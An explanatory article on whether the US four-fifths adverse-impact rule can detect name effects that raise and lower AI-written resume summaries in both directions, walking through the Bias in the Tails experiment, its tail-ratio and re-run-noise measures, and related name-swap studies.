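# Can the four-fifths rule detect name effects that run in both directions in AI resume summaries?

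## What the four-fifths rule measures and what a two-directional name effect is

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb for spotting hiring procedures that let through a smaller share of one race, sex or ethnic group than of another. If one group's share is less than four-fifths of the share for the most successful group, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of "adverse impact", a legal term for when a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it to. The rule was written in 1978 with procedures like written tests and height requirements in mind, but today the procedure may be a language model that reads resumes.

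A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given all the text so far. An employer can give it a resume, a job description and an instruction to describe how well the two fit, and it returns a short paragraph. A recruiter may then read the paragraph in place of the resume, or read it first and come to the resume with the paragraph already in mind. Or the employer may feed the paragraph to a second model, which turns it into a score, and interview only the applicants above some cutoff. Screening by software of one kind or another is now ordinary: Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, notes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. (Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the laws against job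 discrimination.)

Most of an AI resume summary condenses the applicant's past jobs, tasks and years of experience. One sentence, the evaluative sentence, judges how well the applicant suits the job. The model also reads the applicant's name, which can affect what it writes even if the summary never mentions the name. In an April 2026 experiment, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the name left most summaries much the same but occasionally changed the evaluative sentence a great deal, for better about as often as for worse. Whether the four-fifths rule can detect such an effect depends on what the rule counts.

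### What goes into the ratio

The four-fifths rule is part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Justice and the Department of Labor adopted in August 1978. Two sets of federal guidelines existed at the time, and the agencies wanted a single federal position. The Guidelines' future is now in doubt. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they violate the Constitution, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review.

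The four-fifths rule (29 CFR 1607.4(D); EEOC, 2024) compares groups' selection rates, where a selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a hiring step. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact and generally do not treat a ratio above 0.80 as such evidence.

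Suppose 100 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of the As and 21 of the Bs pass the resume screen. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, and the screen fails the four-fifths rule. Had four more Bs passed, their selection rate would have been 50%, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the screen would have satisfied this rule of thumb.

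The Guidelines allow exceptions to the rule for both small and large gaps. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged people of one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If five people from each group apply, and four As and three Bs pass, the ratio is 0.75, but one more B passing would have raised it to 1.00, so the gap is weak evidence of adverse impact. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked for similar employers elsewhere. A gap may also not count when special recruiting has brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants.

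The calculation needs only two counts for each group, how many applied and how many passed. Employers should have those anyway, because the Guidelines call for records of impact by race, sex and ethnic group. The ratio does not depend on which of the 50 Bs passed. If a B who passed and a B who failed had traded places, every number above would be the same. That is sensible for a rule about groups, but it matters when applicants trade places because of their names.

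### Two gates before anyone has to show that a screen works

The impact ratio also decides whether the harder questions come up at all.

Under section 1607.3(A), a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or met a separate alternative in the Guidelines. Validating a procedure means showing that it is related to the job, and the Guidelines accept three kinds of study. A criterion-related study shows that results on the procedure correlate with important elements of job performance. A content study shows that the procedure samples important parts of the work, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. The employer should also look for alternatives that would work about equally well with less adverse impact, and use the one with the least.

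If a selection procedure has no adverse impact, the Guidelines do not require a validity study, even if the procedure is poor at identifying qualified candidates.

A second condition, in section 1607.4(C), is called the "bottom line." Hiring usually has several steps, and the agencies look first at the whole process. If the whole process shows adverse impact, the employer should examine each step. If it does not, the agencies usually will not expect the employer to check or validate the individual steps, and will not take enforcement action over them. Suppose 100 As and 100 Bs apply, an AI resume screen passes 50 As and 35 Bs, and interviewers then hire ten from each group. The screen has an impact ratio of 0.70, but the whole process has a ratio of 1.00, so the agencies would ordinarily not scrutinize the screen.

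As exceptions, the agencies will still expect a check on a step that plays a large part in continuing job assignments caused by past discrimination, or on a kind of requirement that courts or agencies have already found unrelated to similar jobs. The Guidelines give height, weight and no-arrest-record requirements as examples of the second. The agencies may also ask for a check in other "unusual circumstances". An AI summariser doesn't obviously fit either named exception, though "unusual circumstances" could be read broadly enough to cover it. The bottom line also describes only how the agencies will use their discretion, which is weaker than a finding that the step is lawful.

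The questions behind the gates are the ones most likely to expose a problem with a name-sensitive summariser. According to Burrows, the civil rights question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. If a summary turns from warm to lukewarm because the name changed, it fails that test for that applicant. The EEOC regulation also calls for selection procedures to be "administered and scored under standardized conditions", which is hard to reconcile with a verdict that changes with the name. But that provision is in the part on validity studies, which is reached only after the first gate.

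A validity study might also miss the problem. A criterion-related study has to show a meaningful correlation between the screen's results and job performance across many people, and a screen can meet that standard while still treating a few of them according to their names. Still, an employer who has to study its screen has a chance of finding the problem. Whether it has to depends on whether the name effect changes the selection rates, which in turn depends on whether the effect runs in one direction or both.

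### Three shapes a name effect can take

A name swap means running the same resume through a model with only the applicant's name changed. The outputs for one resume and one job, across all the names tested, form a matched group. Nghiem and colleagues used matched groups of eight, with one name for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Two names are enough to show the patterns.

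The table shows four invented resumes, each screened twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. The screen scores each resume from 1 to 10, and 6 or higher is a pass.

| Pattern | Name | Resume 1 | Resume 2 | Resume 3 | Resume 4 | Average | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-directional bias | A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 3 of 4 |
| | B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 2 of 4 |
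| Unequal spread | A | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 | 2 of 4 |
| | B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.0 | 2 of 4 |
| Two-directional instability | A | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.0 | 2 of 4 |
| | B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 | 2 of 4 |

**One-directional bias** is a name effect that on average helps one group and hurts another. Here every resume loses a point under the B name. The averages differ, the selection rates are 75% and 50%, and the impact ratio is 0.67. People usually mean this kind of harm when they talk about a biased screen, and the four-fifths rule is well suited to detecting it.

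With **unequal spread**, the groups have the same average score, but one group's scores are more dispersed. In the table, the B name lowers the scores of weak resumes and raises those of strong ones. At a cutoff of 6, the impact ratio is 1.00. At a cutoff of 5, all four resumes pass under the A name but only two pass under the B name, for a ratio of 0.50. At a cutoff of 8, only the B versions pass. The same scores can therefore satisfy the rule, or fail it to the disadvantage of either group, depending on the employer's cutoff.

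**Two-directional instability**, which Nghiem and colleagues call "symmetric instability", means that individual results change with the name, but gains and losses balance and every group has the same score distribution. In the example, resume 2 passes only under the B name and resume 3 passes only under the A name. The A and B rows contain the same four numbers in a different order, so their averages and spreads match, and the impact ratio is 1.00 at every cutoff that lets anyone through. Half the resumes here get a different result depending on the name, far more than anyone would expect in a real screen, but a rarer effect would be no easier to see in the group totals.

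The table also gives each resume's score under both names, while an employer has only one of those scores because each applicant sends in one resume under one name. If the owner of resume 3 has a B name, that person gets a 5 and a rejection, and nothing in the employer's records shows that the same resume would have scored 7 under an A name. To find that out, someone has to swap the name and score the resume again.

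Nghiem and colleagues consider a two-directional name effect to be bias even if no group loses overall, because it violates counterfactual fairness, the standard that a decision about someone should be the same had the person belonged to a different group. Balance across groups does not help the person with resume 3. One might reasonably suspect, however, that the name has little to do with the differences and that these systems are simply erratic. A summariser that gives different verdicts on the same resume from one day to the next would also give different verdicts under two names. Testing this explanation takes two more measurements.

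### Counting flips, and the noise underneath them

The flip rate is the share of name swaps that change a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. In the table, at a cutoff of 6, it is one in four under one-directional bias, zero under unequal spread and two in four under two-directional instability. Because it counts changes in both directions, gains and losses that would cancel in the selection rates add up in the flip rate. It therefore doesn't show which group gains, and a high flip rate can occur with a heavy bias against one group or with no bias.

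With eight names per resume there are 28 possible pairs of names, and Nghiem and colleagues count the pairs that disagree. If $k$ of the eight versions pass, each passing version disagrees with each of the $8-k$ failing ones, so the flip rate for that resume is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

If all eight versions pass or all eight fail, the share of pairs that disagree is zero. If one version differs from the other seven, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree, or 25%. The maximum is 16 of 28, or about 57%, when four versions pass and four fail. The share can't reach 100% because versions on the same side of the cutoff agree with each other.

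The share of resumes with at least one disagreement between names is well above the average flip rate. A flip rate of 5%, for example, could come from 20 resumes in 100 on which one name gets a different result from the other seven, or from about 9 in 100 on which the names split four against four.

Some of those disagreements would have happened without any change of name. Re-run noise is the variation in a model's output when the same resume is run again under the same name. Language models often pick their next word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, the software and hardware that run them do not always produce identical text. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 resumes twice each under the same names, and 50 of them change from pass to fail or back. The auditor then runs each resume under two different names, and 70 change. Only the extra 20 are evidence of a name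 effect. For any one of the 70 resumes, a single pair of runs can't show whether the name caused the change.

*Bias in the Tails* locates the name effect in the tails of the distribution of differences between two versions of one resume. "Tails" here does not refer to the best and worst applicants. The researchers scored each evaluative sentence on how subjective its wording was and how far it presented the applicant as someone who acts on their own initiative. They measured how much those scores changed between re-runs under the same name, and set a threshold that only the largest 5% of these changes exceeded. A name swap falls in the tail if it changes the score by more than that threshold.

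The tail contains applicants whose evaluations change markedly with the name, even if their qualifications are middling. A brilliant applicant whose summary is equally glowing under all eight names is far from it. This is different from comparing the top and bottom scorers of each group, which is what "check the tails" would suggest to most people.

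## The experiment that found the effect in AI resume summaries

Nghiem and colleagues wanted to compare summaries of the same resume under different names, and to do it often enough to detect rare effects. Real resumes differ in too many ways, so the researchers assembled synthetic ones. They took the career histories from OpenResume, a dataset of about 3,000 synthetic candidates modelled on real careers, which lists each candidate's jobs and how long they lasted but not what the candidate did in them. To fill that gap, they copied four tasks for each job word for word from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, with one analytical, one managerial, one technical and one social task. They gave every applicant a bachelor's degree.

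This gave them 1,073 careers covering 232 job titles, from software developer to funeral home manager. They made up to five versions of each career by drawing different tasks, which produced 5,118 resumes. They matched each resume with three real job postings from Indeed, LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter, and kept only postings close to the applicant's latest job so that no applicant was plainly unsuited to the work.

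Each resume then carried eight names in turn, typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. The first names came from a pool of 320 that Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) compiled for *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, an earlier experiment on AI hiring recommendations. They chose names strongly associated with one racial or ethnic group in US voter and mortgage records. The new experiment used only four surnames: Schwartz for white applicants, Washington for Black applicants, Vazquez for Hispanic applicants and Yang for Asian applicants.

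The summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three models whose trained parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers switched off the usual randomness in word choice and had each model summarise every resume twice under every name, to see how much the text changes when the name stays the same. With 5,118 resumes, three postings, eight names, four models and two runs, that makes 982,656 summaries.

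The prompt required exactly four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only the tasks on the resume. The fourth, the evaluative sentence, had to explain how that experience aligns with the job. Because it had to explain how the experience aligns, not whether it does, the fourth sentence is nearly always favourable, and a name can mostly change only what gets praised and how strongly. The prompt also instructed the models to leave out the name and call the applicant "they". Of the summaries, 99.6% left out the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

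The researchers threw out summaries with the wrong format, and then every matched group that no longer had all eight versions, which left 928,568 summaries. The share with the wrong format was between 4.03% and 4.10% for every name group, so the cleaning can't have produced a name effect by itself.

### What stayed the same when the name changed

The summaries barely differed between name groups on coarse measures. Average length differed by less than one word, and tone differed by no more than about 0.01 on a dictionary-based sentiment scale from −1 to 1.

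The researchers checked the summaries' facts with MiniCheck, a program that estimates how likely it is that a source text supports a given sentence. Support was highest for the first sentence of a summary and lowest for the third. In GPT-4o-mini's third sentences, the estimate varied by 0.30 on average across the eight names, but most estimates stayed above 0.5, the level at which MiniCheck counts a sentence as supported. One of the researchers then read 50 third sentences to which MiniCheck had given low scores. Forty were fair paraphrases of the resume, seven added some spin, and three stated something that wasn't in the resume.

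From this, Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the factual part is largely stable and that the name effect comes mainly from the evaluative sentence. Their word counts make that less clear. They measured how much vocabulary two versions of a sentence share, and compared pairs written under different names with pairs written under the same name. If the name mainly affected the evaluative sentence, which is the fourth, shared vocabulary should drop most there when the names differ. In all four models, it dropped at least as much in the third sentence, which is supposed to be factual. On a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, the drop for Qwen was 0.070 in the third sentence and 0.050 in the fourth, and for Gemma it was 0.056 and 0.052.

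So the name also affects which facts a summary includes or how it words them. We don't know whether this makes the factual sentences more or less flattering, because the researchers scored agency and subjectivity, the two qualities they cared most about, only in the evaluative sentence.

### Scoring a sentence for agency

"Agency" here means how far a sentence presents someone as taking initiative and making decisions, rather than helping out or following instructions. The researchers scored each sentence's agency from 0 to 1 with the Language Agency Classifier, a small neural network trained on sentences that people had labelled.

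In one example, Llama wrote two sentences about the same applicant for a chief executive's job. Under an Asian woman's name, the sentence mentioned the ability to "direct staff, collaborate with the board, and communicate effectively with stakeholders" and had an agency score of 0.08. Under a Black man's name, it mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" and scored 0.90. Nghiem and colleagues describe this as a shift from capacity to ownership, with the woman presented as able to direct staff and the man as having experience in staff management.

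Some recruiters would notice that difference and others wouldn't. The researchers chose their examples from the 100 largest gaps for each model, so these should be the clearest cases, yet several are subtler than the one about the chief executive. The agency score can evidently change a lot without a big change in meaning. In a GPT-4o-mini pair, it fell from 0.97 to 0.06 when the job's "collaborative and innovative environment" became its "collaborative and communicative aspects", along with a few other small edits. In a Gemma pair, "student mentorship, curriculum development, research, and collaboration" scored 0.92, and "teaching, advising, and research" scored 0.04.

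The subjectivity score is even more sensitive to small changes in wording. It comes from TextBlob, a program that looks up words in a dictionary that rates how opinionated they are. Adding a remark that the applicant's tasks are "key responsibilities of the role" moved one of Llama's sentences from 0 to 1. The subjectivity results broadly resemble the agency results, but agency is more informative and better predicted the results of the hiring simulation.

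### Setting the tail threshold

With nearly a million summaries, some large gaps in agency will occur by chance, so the researchers set the tail threshold, $\tau$, from re-runs under the same name.

For each model, it is the 95th percentile of the absolute differences in agency between two such runs. The measure of a name effect is how much more often a name swap exceeds it:

$$\text{tail ratio}=\frac{\text{share of name swaps with a difference above }\tau}{\text{share of same-name re-runs with a difference above }\tau}.$$

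The ratio is 1 if changing the name produces as many large differences as generating the summary again with the same name, and 2 if it produces twice as many.

For each model, the table lists the pair of name groups with the highest tail ratio. The two direction columns show how often the difference exceeded the threshold in favour of the first group and in favour of the second.

| Model | Most affected pair | Threshold | Tail ratio | First group favoured | Second group favoured | Average difference, same name | Average difference, name swapped |
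|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Asian men, white women | 0.169 | 1.93 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Llama | Asian men, white women | 0.227 | 1.76 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| Qwen | Black men, Hispanic women | 0.282 | 1.51 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 0.054 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Asian men, Hispanic women | 0.327 | 1.06 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 0.079 | 0.081 |

With Gemma, swapping an Asian man's name for a white woman's produced a large change in agency in about 9.6% of cases, nearly twice the rate for re-runs. The changes went up about as often as down, and the average signed change was −0.001. Across all models and name groups, upward and downward changes differed by at most 4.7 percentage points of all large changes, roughly a 52 to 48 split. An auditor who compared only the average agency of each group would not detect the effect.

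These are the most affected pairs. Gemma's average tail ratio across all swaps involving a given name group ranges from 1.60 for Black men to 1.77 for Hispanic women, and GPT-4o-mini's ranges from 1.01 to 1.04. Hispanic names often have among the highest ratios in the downloadable models, but every group is affected.

A model can have a low tail ratio and still be erratic. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest ratio but also the least repeatable sentences. Only 28% of its same-name pairs had identical agency scores, compared with 77% of Gemma's, so its threshold is nearly double Gemma's. It also has the largest average difference after a name swap. There is no sign that the name is responsible for that difference, but an applicant still has more reason to worry about a bad run from GPT-4o-mini than about having the wrong name with Gemma.

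The result doesn't depend on using the 95th percentile as the threshold. When the researchers moved the threshold to the 90th or 99th percentile, the ratios for the three downloadable models stayed about the same or rose, which fits an effect concentrated in rare, large changes.

Nghiem and colleagues also looked at which cases fell beyond the threshold. Resumes listing more jobs were more likely to, and in most comparisons resumes that matched the posting well were less likely to. Jobs that involve leadership or personal judgement were over-represented among these cases. Name length made no difference, but swaps between names of the same race caused fewer large changes than swaps between races. The researchers take this as evidence that the models respond to what a name suggests about race and gender, not to its spelling.

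That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because names of the same race share a surname in this experiment. A swap within a race changes only the first name, while a swap between races changes both names. Changing more of the input could by itself cause more changes in the output. Repeating the experiment with several surnames per group would separate the two explanations.

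### From wording to hiring scores

To test whether the shifts in wording could change how applicants are rated, the researchers had two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers and score applicants from 1 to 10 on competence, agency and overall fit for the job. Each model scored 5,000 matched groups separately from the original resume with the name on it, the evaluative sentence alone, and the full four-sentence summary.

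The table shows the results for overall fit when Gemma wrote the summaries. The average gap is the average difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores for each pairing of a resume and a job. The flip rate uses a passing score of 6.

| Judge | What the judge read | Average gap | Matched groups with a gap of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Resume | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
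| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Resume | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scores based on the evaluative sentence alone are clearly the least stable. Nghiem and colleagues write that using it alone roughly doubles the gaps and triples the large disagreements, but these figures are rounded up somewhat. The average gap doubles with Gemma as the judge but grows by only 40% with GPT-4o-mini, and gaps of two points or more become about two and a half times as common with either judge.

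But few employers would throw away three-quarters of a summary and score the rest. In the more realistic case, where the judge scores the full summary, the flip rate is 4.4% with each judge. When the judge scores the resume itself, the rate is 5.6% with one judge and 2.9% with the other. Going by these numbers, scoring a summary instead of the resume doesn't make the outcome much more or less dependent on the name.

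The flip rates for resumes and full summaries stay close at other cutoffs, and the average gap, which doesn't involve a cutoff, supports the same conclusion. The choice of cutoff could have mattered because the judges score summaries higher than resumes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, average fit was about 5.6 for resumes and 7.0 for Gemma's full summaries, so more of the summaries are well above a 6.

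### Did the summaries remove the directional bias?

The judges scored some groups higher than others when they read resumes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Black women and Hispanic women averaged 5.66 for fit on a ten-point scale, while white men averaged 5.50. The highest and lowest groups differed by 0.17 points, compared with 0.04 for the evaluative sentences that Gemma wrote and 0.02 for its full summaries.

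Nghiem and colleagues write that the pattern for resumes echoes their earlier findings, but it does so only loosely. Both experiments show that names can shift an AI's hiring judgement, but the favoured groups differ. The models that Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B, preferred white women's names. In the new experiment, white women scored below Black and Hispanic applicants of either sex.

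The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. The test ranks all 40,000 scores together and checks whether some groups rank higher on average than others. They ran twelve tests for each kind of input, one for every combination of three ratings, two judges, and two sets of matched groups (one set for each model that wrote summaries).

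Of the 12 tests on resumes, 11 found a significant difference, but none of the tests on full summaries did. For the evaluative sentence alone, five of the six tests were significant when Gemma had written the sentence, and none of the six were when GPT-4o-mini had. The paper misleadingly states, in a passage about judges, that no test reached significance "under GPT-4o-mini". That is true of GPT-4o-mini as the writer, but when it was the judge, two of the three tests on Gemma's sentences were significant. All the effects are tiny, with name group accounting for at most 0.14% of the variation in scores for resumes and 0.03% for evaluative sentences.

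The Kruskal–Wallis test is also poorly suited to detecting small effects in this design. It treats the eight sets of scores as unrelated samples of applicants, but they come from the same resumes under different names, so the large differences between resumes hide small differences between names. A test that compared each resume's scores under different names would be more likely to detect a slight tilt in the full summaries, though any tilt would be small because the group averages are only 0.02 points apart.

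The summaries reduced the directional bias because they almost never show the judge the name, which appears on the resume. Any remaining effect of the name has to come through the summary's wording, and the changes in wording had no consistent direction. Scoring the resumes directly was already unstable, and with the full summaries the instability stayed about the same while the directional bias went away. The phrase "symmetric instability" suggests that summaries replace one kind of bias with another, which is a less accurate description of the full summaries.

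### How far the evaluative sentence carries

An unusually warm or cool evaluative sentence at the end of a summary still seems to change the score for a minority of applicants, even after three factual sentences. The researchers looked at the full summaries' scores in the tenth of matched groups where that sentence varied most in agency. When Gemma wrote the summaries and GPT-4o-mini judged them, 15.2% of these groups had a gap of two points or more in fit, against 5.1% of the rest. When GPT-4o-mini judged the resumes instead, the figures were 7.2% and 5.3%. The effect is much weaker for summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, at 7.8% against 6.1%.

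Nghiem and colleagues call this anchoring and write that the framing partly overrides the facts even when the full resume is available. Their experiment doesn't test that, because the judges in this condition read the summary but not the resume. A recruiter who has both might well correct for an odd sentence in the summary.

The researchers also compared all 28 pairs of names within each matched group and found that a larger difference in agency goes with a larger difference in fit when the judge reads only the evaluative sentence. With subjectivity held constant, an agency gap of 0.82, as in the chief executive example, goes with a fit gap that is about 1.2 points larger when GPT-4o-mini is the judge and about 2.0 points larger when Gemma is. That is enough to move many applicants across a cutoff. However, differences in agency and subjectivity together account for only 9% of the variation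 in the fit gap for one judge and 17% for the other.

Among the groups whose sentences varied most in agency, each of the eight kinds of name scored highest, and scored lowest, about as often as chance predicts. Gemma's summaries had only 446 such groups, or about 56 for each kind of name, so a modest imbalance could have gone undetected.

### The audit that nobody ran

Nghiem and colleagues write that a standard group-level audit would give the evaluative sentences "a clean bill of health", but they didn't run the kind of audit US regulators use. The paper reports average scores and flip rates. It doesn't report a selection rate for any group, and therefore has no impact ratio. They inferred their claim about standard audits from the Kruskal–Wallis tests and the balance of the changes. The inference is reasonable, since flips that balance out leave the selection rates unchanged.

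Someone else could calculate the ratio from each judge's score for each version of each resume, together with the name group. The researchers say they have released their data and code, but they don't specify whether the release includes the judges' scores. If it has only the summaries, the two judges would have to be run again, using the prompts printed in the paper.

The published averages already allow a rough estimate. Because scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a group's average score equals 1 plus the sum of its selection rates at the cutoffs from 2 to 10. The difference between two groups' averages is therefore the sum of the gaps in their selection rates:

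$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B=\sum_{c=2}^{10}\bigl(p_A(c)-p_B(c)\bigr),$$

where $p_A(c)$ is group A's selection rate when the cutoff is $c$.

For full summaries with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the largest difference in averages was 0.02, so the gaps at all nine cutoffs add up to about two percentage points. Unless large gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the impact ratio would be close to 1 at any cutoff that passes a sizable share of applicants, which supports the researchers' inference.

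For the resumes, where the judge's bias did have a direction, the gaps add up to about 17 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, if they fell evenly on three cutoffs, each would be just under six points, and the impact ratio would drop below 0.80 only where the most successful group's selection rate was under about 28%. An employer who passed half the applicants would comfortably satisfy the four-fifths rule. So the rule might miss the directional effect because it is small, as well as the balanced effect, whose gaps cancel out.

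### How much weight the experiment can bear

The study appeared in April 2026 and then in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. All four models it tested date from 2024, and the three downloadable ones are small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about newer or larger models. The four already differ a good deal from one another, which leaves little basis for guessing how another model would behave.

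The judges were also language models. No recruiter or other hiring professional read the summaries, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. People might not notice word choices, such as "innovative" rather than "communicative", that change the agency score, or they might be influenced by things that neither score measures.

The resumes in this experiment contain less information than real ones, and the experiment can't show whether that makes its estimates of the name effect too low or too high. Nghiem and colleagues argue that the estimates are conservative, because real resumes contain other signals of race and gender, such as clubs, schools and ways of writing, which could add to the effect of the name. But real resumes also contain more information about what a person has achieved, which could reduce the name's influence.

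The biggest weakness in the evidence concerns the hiring scores. The researchers compared name swaps with same-name re-runs when they analyzed wording, but not in the hiring simulation, so the flip rates are not adjusted for re-run noise. The wording of GPT-4o-mini's summaries hardly responded to the name beyond ordinary noise, while Gemma's showed the strongest name effect. Yet when GPT-4o-mini judged applicants on the evaluative sentence alone, the average score gap was 0.80 for its own sentences and 0.74 for Gemma's. Much of the 4.4% flip rate for full summaries could therefore be noise as well. The resumes most sensitive to a name swap were also mostly ones whose summaries changed when the name stayed the same.

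## Is it the name? Re-run noise and other name-swap experiments

Nghiem and colleagues measured how far sensitivity to the name overlaps with re-run noise. They took the matched groups in which at least one of the 28 pairs of names differed by more than the tail threshold, and checked whether the results for any of the eight names also differed by more than the threshold between two runs with the same name. This happened in 72% to 88% of those groups, depending on the model and on whether they scored agency or subjectivity. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%.

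The table gives the figures for agency.

| Model | Groups with a large change on a re-run | Groups with a large change on a name swap | Share of the name-swap groups that also changed on a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21% | 26% | 82% |
| Llama | 21% | 27% | 78% |
| Qwen | 21% | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 29% | 72% |

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that a name swap mostly amplifies existing fragility, and they treat the remaining 12% to 28% as cases where the name destabilizes an otherwise stable summary. The point about fragility holds up, but the remainder is a poor measure of the name's effect. A group has 28 chances to cross the threshold through a name swap and only eight through a re-run, so some groups will cross it only in a name swap by luck. GPT-4o-mini's agency scores hardly respond to the name beyond ordinary noise, yet it has the largest remainder in the table,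 at 28%, while Gemma responds most and has the smallest, at 18%.

The overlap doesn't rule out a name effect either. When two wordings are about equally likely, either a re-run or a new name can switch the output from one to the other. If the name causes the switch, the applicant still gets a different evaluation because of the name. For Gemma, name swaps produced large changes up to 1.93 times as often as re-runs did, so changing the name has an effect beyond re-run noise.

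The researchers also suggest using the overlap as a simple safeguard. An employer would run each summary twice under the same name and have a person review the unstable ones, which they expect to catch about three-quarters of the high-risk cases. But that figure comes from re-running all eight names. An employer has only one name per applicant, and the threshold is defined so that only 5% of single re-runs cross it. Since 26% to 29% of groups have a large change in agency on some name swap, one re-run per applicant would catch fewer than one in five of those groups.

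### Why a noisy model can have a tail ratio near 1

The tail ratio is relative to re-run noise, which is high for GPT-4o-mini. Its agency score moved by more than 0.233 in one re-run out of ten. Gemma's most disruptive name swap moved the score by more than 0.169, a lower threshold, in only 9.6% of cases.

Across the four models, the highest tail ratio falls steadily as re-run noise rises, from Gemma through Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o-mini. Four models are too few to prove much, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect if any small edit to the resume disturbed all four to a similar degree. A model that always returns the same text for the same input has zero re-run noise, so if an extra space in the resume ever changed its output, its ratio for extra spaces would be infinite. The three models with high ratios may be sensitive to race and gender, or they may just be very repeatable when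 the input stays the same.

Part of the difference in noise may come from how the models were run rather than from the models themselves. The researchers ran the three downloadable models on their own hardware but sent GPT-4o-mini's prompts to OpenAI's servers. They note that they didn't control how the software batched requests, which can affect the output.

### The swap that the experiment left out

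A re-run uses the same input, but a name swap changes it, so re-runs alone cannot show whether race and gender matter. An experiment also needs swaps between two names from the same group, such as two names typical of Black women. If those change the summary as often as swaps between groups do, the cause is probably the change in text rather than the race or gender the name suggests. Nghiem and colleagues had 40 first names per group but ran each resume under only one name per group, so they could not make this comparison.

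Their closest substitute is to compare swaps within and between races, but the shared surnames confound that comparison. Compared with swaps that changed both race and gender, swaps that changed only gender had 1% to 30% lower odds of a large change, depending on the model and the score. Swaps that changed only race had 0% to 6% lower odds.

That pattern could mean that the model responds to race and mostly ignores gender, but it could also come from the number of changed words. A gender-only swap keeps the surname, while a race-only swap replaces both names, as the baseline swap does. If the number of changed words explains the pattern, the odds for the race-only swap should be close to the baseline odds, and they are. Name length had no effect, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because two names can have the same number of letters and share none of them.

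A small part of the result does support their reading. Race-only swaps were slightly less disruptive than the baseline in six of the eight combinations of model and score. Both kinds of swap replace the whole name, so there would be no difference if only the amount of new text mattered. The difference suggests a slight response to gender, though spelling could also contribute, since many women's names have endings that few men's names have.

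### What happens when researchers add a harmless edit

Medical research shows how much a control of this kind can change the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They also used the medical cases from MedPerturb, an earlier paper that had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. When they compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the paraphrase.

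Some effects remain after this control. With the same method, Yang and colleagues found a small but clear gender bias when models classified people's occupations from short biographies.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues ran the missing swap on resume-ranking software. They tested four embedding models, which turn each resume and the job posting into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how similar their lists are to the posting's. Every applicant had the surname Williams, so only the first name changed. The researchers counted how often a resume dropped out of the top 5, 10 or 100 after a change.

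On their synthetic resumes, this happened after about 32% of swaps on average, whether the swap changed race or gender. Swaps between two equally common names from the same group gave very similar rates. Replacing the line breaks in a resume with spaces, which changes no words, pushed out 28%. For Mistral's model, this spacing change removed 73% of the top five.

Most of the sensitivity to names in these rankings therefore seems to be sensitivity to text in general, but some of it is not. Mistral's model dropped 63% of its top five when men's names became women's, but only 28% when women's names became men's. General fragility wouldn't produce this asymmetry, so a model can evidently be both fragile and biased. Seshadri and colleagues also studied AI-written summaries, but they ran the same-group swaps only on the rankings, so we don't know how much of the summaries' sensitivity to names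 is general.

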